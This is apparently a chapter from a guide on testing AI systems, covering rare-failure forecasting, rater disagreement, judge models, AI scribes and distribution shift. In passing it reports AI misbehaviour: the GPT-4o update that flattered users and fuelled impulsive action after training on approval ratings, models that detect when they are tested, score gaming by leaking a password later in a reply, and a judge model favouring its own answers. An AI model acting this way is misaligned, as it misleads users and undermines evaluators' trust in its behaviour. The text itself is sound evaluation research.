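Even when a system's answers are random, the rule of three gives a valid limit on the average failure rate if testers draw one answer per question with the same settings as in real use. The limit is unreliable if they test the likeliest answer but release a product that samples its answers, or if they run 300 questions ten times each and count them as 3,000 separate tests. A question that passes once can also fail on another try. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, roughly once in a million tries, but roughly once in five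 for the worst of 25 rewordings.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass or fail result shows little about how likely a failure was. A model can pass on two questions even if its chance of giving a bad answer was 10% on one and one in a billion on the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases a forecasting method on this difference. It is the main attempt to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

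They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour, over repeated random answers, its elicitation probability. The method first estimates this probability p for every query in the test set and converts it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The conversion stretches tiny probabilities so they fit on the same scale as large ones. A higher score still means a riskier query.

Next, the forecaster ranks the queries. In a test set of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 is as risky as the top one, about one in 500 is as risky as the second, and so on. Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

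log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The riskiest query in a deployment of n queries should be about as rare as one in n. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for that query's forecast score gives −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

Take an invented case in which the line puts the one-in-100 query at a probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 query at 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds the same 0.29 to the score:

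| Queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A test that sampled one answer per query would very likely have found no failures here, but the forecast is that at least one of a million users will ask a question that the system answers badly about one time in twenty.

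The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It shows that the highest values from many different distributions tend toward one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight far enough out. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that shape, but they still have to assume it, and they also have to assume that ten queries from a small test are far enough out.

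The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose risk exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries when each is answered once. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, a million queries with a one-in-a-million risk each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### How well the forecasts did

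Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured risk as the probability that a model would respond with one fixed sentence containing the answer. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

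72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is impressive for failures that the test set may not contain. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Larger test sets helped. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

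A model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so a fixed sentence also represents one poorly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword.

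Jones and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. With only ten points, the line depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set, and the method gives no margin of error. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They expect the line to extend to a billion queries, but nobody has shown that it does.

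The most thorough later test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. It used prompts that people had typed into a chatbot and that the dataset's makers had marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one case, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

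Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Chance affects every forecast, and with the usual way of placing the points, it tends to make the forecast too high. The true curve may also bend in either direction. For example, when they tried an automated toxicity rating, the forecast was too high, apparently because the rating has a maximum and the line continues past it.

The most worrying cause is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. A more sophisticated curve cannot fix this if behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about behaviour on the rare ones. Likewise, near misses from other patients do not help forecast failures for the patient with the unusual speech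 disorder.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecaster, by training the model until its worst scores fall close to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training that barely altered the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, although they checked for such leaks and found none.

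Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and splitting the rewordings at random would have put versions of the same request in both.

### Making rare failures happen more often

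If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a bad answer to a query, estimating that chance by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its bad answers, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a certain bad answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a bad answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so a provider can use it on its own model but a hospital usually cannot.

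Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only the model's outputs. A tester might run a batch of prompts, keep the tenth with the worst outputs, generate variations that are at least as bad, and keep the worst tenth of those. After four rounds, the remaining prompts represent a one-in-10,000 event. The researchers estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 runs. However, their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and they say the results do not estimate how often anything happens in real use. They add that OpenAI's deployment simulations, which aim for realistic conditions, lose precision once a behaviour is rare enough.

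A hospital could try a version of Jones and colleagues' method on its scribe by running each of 1,000 recordings 100 times and counting how often the notes contain errors, but it would then have 100,000 notes to check. The researchers could work at this scale because a program detected the failures they studied by looking for a keyword, an offensive first word or an overlong answer. A program could probably catch an invented drug in a note too, but detecting an omission would be much harder.

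## Judging outputs that have no single right answer

The rule of three assumes that a reviewer recognises every bad note. For much of what an AI scribe or a chatbot produces, no reviewer can be sure of recognising every bad output. Software testers call this the oracle problem, meaning that they have no reliable and practical way to decide whether an output is correct. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with.

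Testers therefore work with imperfect oracles. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes two mistakes these can lead to, accepting a faulty output (a miss) and rejecting a good one (a false alarm). Every imperfect oracle leads to both mistakes, so a hospital that relies on one needs to know how often each occurs.

### Costly, multiple and disputed answers

Sometimes a right answer exists but takes a long time to find. If a doctor asks whether a patient is allergic to antibiotics and the patient says "mm-hm", the transcript should contain that answer, and anyone can check it against the recording. Checking a whole transcript this way takes at least as long as the conversation did, but two careful listeners will usually agree.

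A clinical note can have several good versions, but with personal advice, competent people disagree about what is good. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and start a business, one sensible adviser may urge caution and another may encourage the plan. The outcome won't show who was right, since a business can fail after a good decision.

Most real outputs combine these difficulties. A further scan can often settle whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, but radiologists can word the finding in many ways and may disagree about whether a faint shadow needs follow-up. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites disagreement rates of roughly 30% to 40% in radiology, and a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases.

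| Output | What checking can settle | Where several answers are fine | Where competent people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Which words the speakers used | Punctuation, filler words | Little, apart from mumbled words |
| X-ray report | Whether a bone is broken | Wording and order of findings | Whether a faint shadow needs follow-up |
| Clinical note | Whether anyone mentioned a drug | Layout and phrasing | Which of the patient's remarks matter |
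| Personal advice | The facts behind the advice | Tone, choice of examples | What the person should do |

A hospital can save money by checking the parts of a note separately. A trained clerk can compare the drug names with the recording, which leaves doctors free to judge whether the note omits something important.

### What disagreement does to a pass mark

Suppose two doctors, A and B, each read the same 100 notes and accept or reject every one.

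| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 notes, which sounds good. But A accepts 88% of the notes and B accepts 87%, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. By chance alone, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the notes and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, for a total of about 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

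kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

Chance agreement is exactly 0.7812. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because both doctors rejected only five of the 20 notes that at least one of them rejected.

Kappa also depends on how common bad notes are. If the doctors still agreed on 85 notes but each rejected about half of all the notes, kappa would be about 0.70. Comparing kappas from test sets with very different failure rates is therefore risky.

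Suppose the hospital will buy the scribe only if at least 90% of its notes are acceptable. The scribe narrowly fails if either doctor grades alone. It scores 80% if a note needs both doctors' approval. If one doctor's approval is enough, it scores 95% and passes. Grading 10,000 notes would reduce the sampling error but would not close the gap between 80% and 95%. The hospital has to decide in advance who grades and how to combine the grades, because those choices determine whether the scribe passes.

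Disagreement is an even bigger problem when failures are rare. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one good note in 100 would report about 30 failures in 3,000 notes even if the scribe made no mistakes.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google employees, that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. They reject universal cut-offs and want clinical and development teams to set pass marks for each application according to its risks. This is sensible, but whether an output passes will still depend on who rates it.

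### Checking relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related. In 1998, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts, Chen, Cheung and Yiu turned this idea into a method called metamorphic testing. A tester who can't work out the square of a long number can still run the program on x and on −x and check that the results match. In general, the tester chooses a relation between inputs and a relation that should then hold between outputs:

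if R_in(x₁, x₂) is true, then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)) should be true

For an AI scribe, the tester could add faint traffic noise to a recording and check that the note still lists the same drugs and doses. Another test could insert a sentence in which the patient says that she also takes ibuprofen. The new note should add ibuprofen and keep everything from the original. The tester can apply one such relation to thousands of recordings without asking a doctor to write reference notes. The experiments with reworded maths problems described earlier worked in much the same way, although the correct answers to those problems were also known.

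A system can pass these tests and still be consistently wrong. A program that returns zero for every number passes the test on squares, and a scribe that always leaves out allergies passes the traffic noise test.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how much this matters. They collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models that newer ones have since replaced. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of tests. Because the questions came from datasets with known answers, the researchers could also check whether the model's original answer was right:

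| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests. In nearly three quarters of those, the relation still held, so the metamorphic test missed the error. In the 11% of tests where the original answer was right but the relation failed, the answer to the altered question was probably wrong, and an ordinary test would not have included that question.

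The method also raises many false alarms. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The false alarms often arose because the alteration had changed the question too much, such as by misspelling "capital" as "apitpul". Others arose because several answers were acceptable. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and the program counted this as an inconsistency.

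Metamorphic tests therefore work best on the parts of a note where a program can compare two outputs exactly, such as drug names and doses. They can't show that a note is good, and testers need another method to find anything the scribe always omits.

### Rubrics, and graders who change their minds

A rubric breaks the question "Is this good?" into narrower ones, such as whether the answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care. Raters can still disagree often on these narrower questions, even though they should be easier to agree on.

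HealthBench, a test of chatbots' answers to health questions that OpenAI published in 2025, includes a large experiment of this kind. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a given criterion. Typically two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of the judgments were favourable, two physicians grading at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. That implies a kappa of a little under 0.4, not much higher than that of the two doctors with their 100 notes.

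Most of the variation in the physicians' judgments, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing or retraining a few graders would have done very little to reduce it.

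Giving graders more information might help more. When the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that the evidence on a question is unsettled. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with very complete case descriptions.

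A rubric also misses any fault its writers did not think of, and people often can't say what they want until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine people building automatic checks for a language model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often such words appeared, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

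The researchers call this criteria drift. It is a change in the graders, unlike the drift in inputs and correct outputs described earlier. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among subject experts and lay users. It also raises the question of whether people are discovering what they really want or just adapting to the outputs in front of them. The participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns could have been doing either.

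A hospital's doctors will probably miss some faults if they write the rubric before reading any notes, but if they revise it while grading, they may lower the standard to suit the product. A reasonable compromise is to revise the rubric on one batch of notes, then grade a new batch without changing it. The rubric still won't cover faults that appear only in the new batch, so graders also need somewhere to record problems that fit none of the criteria.

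### Panels of experts

Experts can also judge an output as a whole, or choose the better of two, without a detailed rubric. Choosing between two outputs is often easier, but it can't show that the better one is good enough to use.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare four AI systems' answers to questions that other physicians had asked in practice. Each physician graded answers in their own specialty without knowing which system wrote each answer. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for accuracy, completeness, usefulness and quality of sources. It was only 0.09 for how easily a doctor could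 verify the answer.

A large panel can average out some of the variation between reviewers, but it can't remove a disagreement about what matters most. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* suggests that such disagreements are common. The study, co-written by staff of Suki, which makes the AI scribe, used two reviewers in each of five specialties. The two in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's note to the AI's for 88% and 65% of visits, while the two in orthopaedics preferred it for 15% and 25%. One physician wrote all the reference notes in each specialty, so some of the difference between specialties may reflect how well that physician wrote.

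Overall, the reviewers preferred the AI notes 47% of the time and the physicians' notes 39% of the time, even though they gave the physicians' notes slightly higher average scores. They found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, and many reviewers apparently cared more about that than about the invented content.

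A comparison in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 was much less favourable to the AI tools. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that researchers from the Veterans Health Administration recorded five standardised primary care visits and obtained notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in every case.

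Federal Practitioner reports that, for each visit, six raters scored three human notes and 11 AI notes on ten qualities, for a maximum of 50 points. The AI notes did worse on all ten, including accuracy, with especially large gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. For a visit about acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. Two visits involved non-English accents, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore medical masks. The gaps were wider in the visits with noise and masks.

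These results seem to contradict both the Suki study, which found little difference in scores, and the small outpatient trial described earlier, in which the scribe scored higher than the clinicians. All three used versions of the same scoring instrument, so the raters' form does not explain the difference. The products, recordings and human notes all differed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared the scribe's notes with notes that clinicians had written for their own appointments. The clinicians in the *Annals* study wrote notes from recordings for an experiment, presumably with fewer interruptions. A claim that a scribe's notes are better than a human's means little unless we know how much time the human had.

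A hospital can't use the *Annals* study to choose a product, because the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for individual vendors. They also scored unedited drafts, which might be worse than the notes that reach patients' records after a clinician has corrected them. The study still gives strong reason to review such drafts carefully before filing them.

### Judge models

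Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the output and instructions, often with a rubric and the source material, and returns a score or picks the better of two outputs. It can grade thousands of notes in the time a doctor needs for one.

Judge models often agree fairly well with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from 2023 to early 2026. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, judge models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78) across ten studies that reported it. Agreement was generally higher for narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking individual facts in a hospital summary (89%), than for subjective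 tasks, such as rating mental health counselling (73%).

These figures depend on how researchers define agreement with experts. In one study, a judge model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. In another, agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59, because most outputs received the same grade. Small changes to the task can also lower agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked a set of medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them.

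A judge can also be good at one criterion and poor at another. For example, it might reliably detect missing facts but be unable to tell whether a treatment is safe. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five judge models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends comparing the judge with physicians separately on each criterion.

The best argument for judge models is that experts disagree too. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. On this argument, if a second doctor is an acceptable grader, so is a model that agrees with the first doctor equally often.

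Physicians and judge models may make different kinds of mistakes. If physicians disagree about a quarter of the notes but favour no particular product, their disagreements will mostly cancel out over many notes. A judge model that gives long answers higher scores will do so every time, so grading more notes only makes the wrong result look more certain. Li and colleagues list several biases of this kind, including higher scores for the first of two answers, for fluent writing, and for text from related models. Testers can deal with the first by showing the two answers in random order, but they can't easily remove the others.

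Feng and colleagues gave three judge models the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which of the four systems was best, but often disagreed about the order of the rest. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, as tau was still only −0.07.

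With only four systems to rank, tau is a crude measure, since swapping two adjacent systems lowers it from 1 to 0.67. There is also reason for caution about the physicians' top choice, a specialised tool called OpenEvidence. Its maker agreed the data collection plan with the researchers and sent out the surveys, and the real-world questions came from the tool's users. These ties to the company matter less for the comparison between physicians and judge models, because both graded the same answers.

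Judge models are still useful for finding notes that a doctor should review, and statisticians can partly correct a judge's counts if experts grade a sample of the same notes. But a high agreement rate from another hospital, or for another criterion, does not justify letting a judge model decide whether a scribe passes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had done well on nearly everything the company measured. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

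The update combined several changes, including ones meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data. OpenAI also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

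Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual review. Staff ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to score a model on subjects such as maths and coding, and on its personality and general usefulness. They also ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm from malicious users. Experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model.

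The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were working on related problems. It gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

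OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

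A larger A/B test of the same kind might well have produced the same wrong result, because it would still have measured whether users liked the model's answers, and flattery can make people like an answer more. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting them. A model that had learned to win approval in ways bad for users would therefore tend to do well on the test. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

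An AI scribe could mislead a hospital in a similar way. If the vendor uses doctors' approvals of drafts to improve the product, and the hospital judges it by the share of drafts its doctors approve, both the improvements and the evaluation will favour notes that look complete and read well. The Suki reviewers preferred notes with more invented content, which suggests this is a real risk.

OpenAI's testers had noticed something that the company's measurements did not cover. The company did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from this episode how reliable such warnings are. But a warning doesn't have to be very reliable to justify a few days of further investigation, especially before a release to hundreds of millions of people. Asking the testers what felt wrong could have led to a specific test for sycophancy.

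OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. The sycophancy tests should help catch the same fault next time. Being able to delay a release when experienced people think something is wrong is probably more useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to measure.

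## Why test results may not carry over to real use

Even if the hospital has many varied test recordings and reviewers who agree on what a good note contains, its results only describe how the scribe performed in the test. In the clinic, the patients and microphones may be different, and doctors may or may not correct the drafts. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently in real use.

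### An X-ray model at a new hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in real use. Much of the evidence about it comes from medical imaging, because researchers can run one model on images from several hospitals and check its answers against doctors' findings.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of neural networks trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. One model reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources of its training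 data, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

The model had probably learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, and a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

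The model therefore recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana as elsewhere, and the 0.931 was the misleading figure. The 0.815 is imprecise, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The researchers had tested the model on patients it had never seen, as testers normally recommend. But those patients came from the same two hospitals as the training patients, so the shortcut worked as well in the test as in training.

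### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

AUC measures only whether a model ranks cases in the right order. To use the model, a hospital also needs a threshold, a score above which the model flags an X-ray. Suppose the threshold is 50, and X-rays showing a disease typically score 60 while healthy ones score 30. If another hospital's scanner lowers every score by 20, the diseased X-rays score 40 and the healthy ones 10, so the model still ranks them correctly but flags none of them.

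In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. On the findings that the datasets shared, the first model's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled those X-rays more accurately. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, the first model's sensitivity to edema (the share of real cases of fluid in the lungs that it flagged) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, or one case out of 121. The second model found none. For some other findings, sensitivity rose.

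*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a Thai study of another chest X-ray system, reports a milder version of the same result. The system's average AUC was 0.994 at the developers' own institution and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. At the original threshold, though, it detected only 67% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, at those hospitals.

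Test results may not carry over when equipment changes, even within a single screening programme. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine, first with one threshold for all the machines and then with the best threshold for each.

| Machine | Median score | Cancers flagged, common threshold | Cancers flagged, own threshold |
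|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7% | 77.1% |

An executive at the vendor said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the low scores on Philips mammograms. The Philips set included only 35 cancers, so the true rate behind the 65.7% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same mammograms they used to evaluate it, which tends to make the results in the last column better than they would be on new patients. Even so, a lower threshold did not bring the Philips results up to the level of the others.

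The safest way to find such problems is a silent trial, in which a system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran one for Google's mammography system at 12 London sites (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set the threshold for recalling women using mammograms from 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. But at one of the two screening services, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the system's recall rate fell to 6.7%. At the other service, the system's rate fell only from 12.3% to 10%.

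Resetting the threshold helps only if the model still ranks cases well in the new setting, and sometimes it doesn't. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* compared five kinds of model across four countries and reported that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models moved to a new population. A model whose AUC falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is not much better than guessing at any threshold.

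Some vendors display a heatmap of the image areas that most influenced the model, hoping that doctors will notice when it highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would reveal errors at a new hospital. They added a measure of how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest to an error detector based on the model's confidence, but the detector barely improved at any site. For one model, a concentrated heatmap was a slight sign of error at the NIH but a sign of correctness in Hanoi, so a detector tuned at the first hospital did worse at the second. The model's confidence was more useful. In Hanoi, 57% of that model's flags were false, and keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%.

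An AI scribe is harder to adjust than an X-ray model because it produces text, not a score that the hospital could recalibrate. Any thresholds are inside the product, for example in a speech detector that selects which sounds to transcribe. If a clinic's microphones record more quietly than those used in the test, the detector might drop soft speech, and the hospital would see only the incomplete notes.

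### What happens when people use the model

Most tests give the model a complete, well-written question and grade its answer. In real use, a person has to decide what to tell the model and then what to do with its reply.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested how much this matters. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

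When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and did not always follow correct suggestions.

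The participants were imagining an illness, whereas someone who is really ill knows more about their symptoms and has more reason to describe them carefully. All three models are also old now, and a newer model may be better at asking for missing details. But another study, with different questions, found a similar gap and investigated where the errors came from.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered such questions by chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. When the models answered the full questions alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. When people used the models, the difference was only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question on their own. A buyer who relied on the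 benchmark would have greatly overestimated how much more GPT-4o would help users than the smaller model.

The benchmark was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right. Across questions, the accuracy of a model tested alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by chance.

Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong, although the model had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of these people had not ignored a correct answer. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message was not a close copy of the question. Many of these messages asked something related but ambiguous, for instance by leaving out information needed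 to solve a maths problem.

People also corrected some of the models' mistakes. With Llama-3.1-8b, they did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. Participants who first answered on their own and then used a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people will do with it, so a hospital can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

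Studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a second model to play the user. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o made too few human mistakes in this role, and so greatly overestimated how well people would do. After they trained it on real conversations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of people using Llama-3.1-8b on new questions. But Llama's accuracy without a user already had a correlation of 0.61. The gain was larger when GPT-4o was also the model being tested, with a correlation of 0.63 for the trained simulated user and 0.49 for the model without a user.

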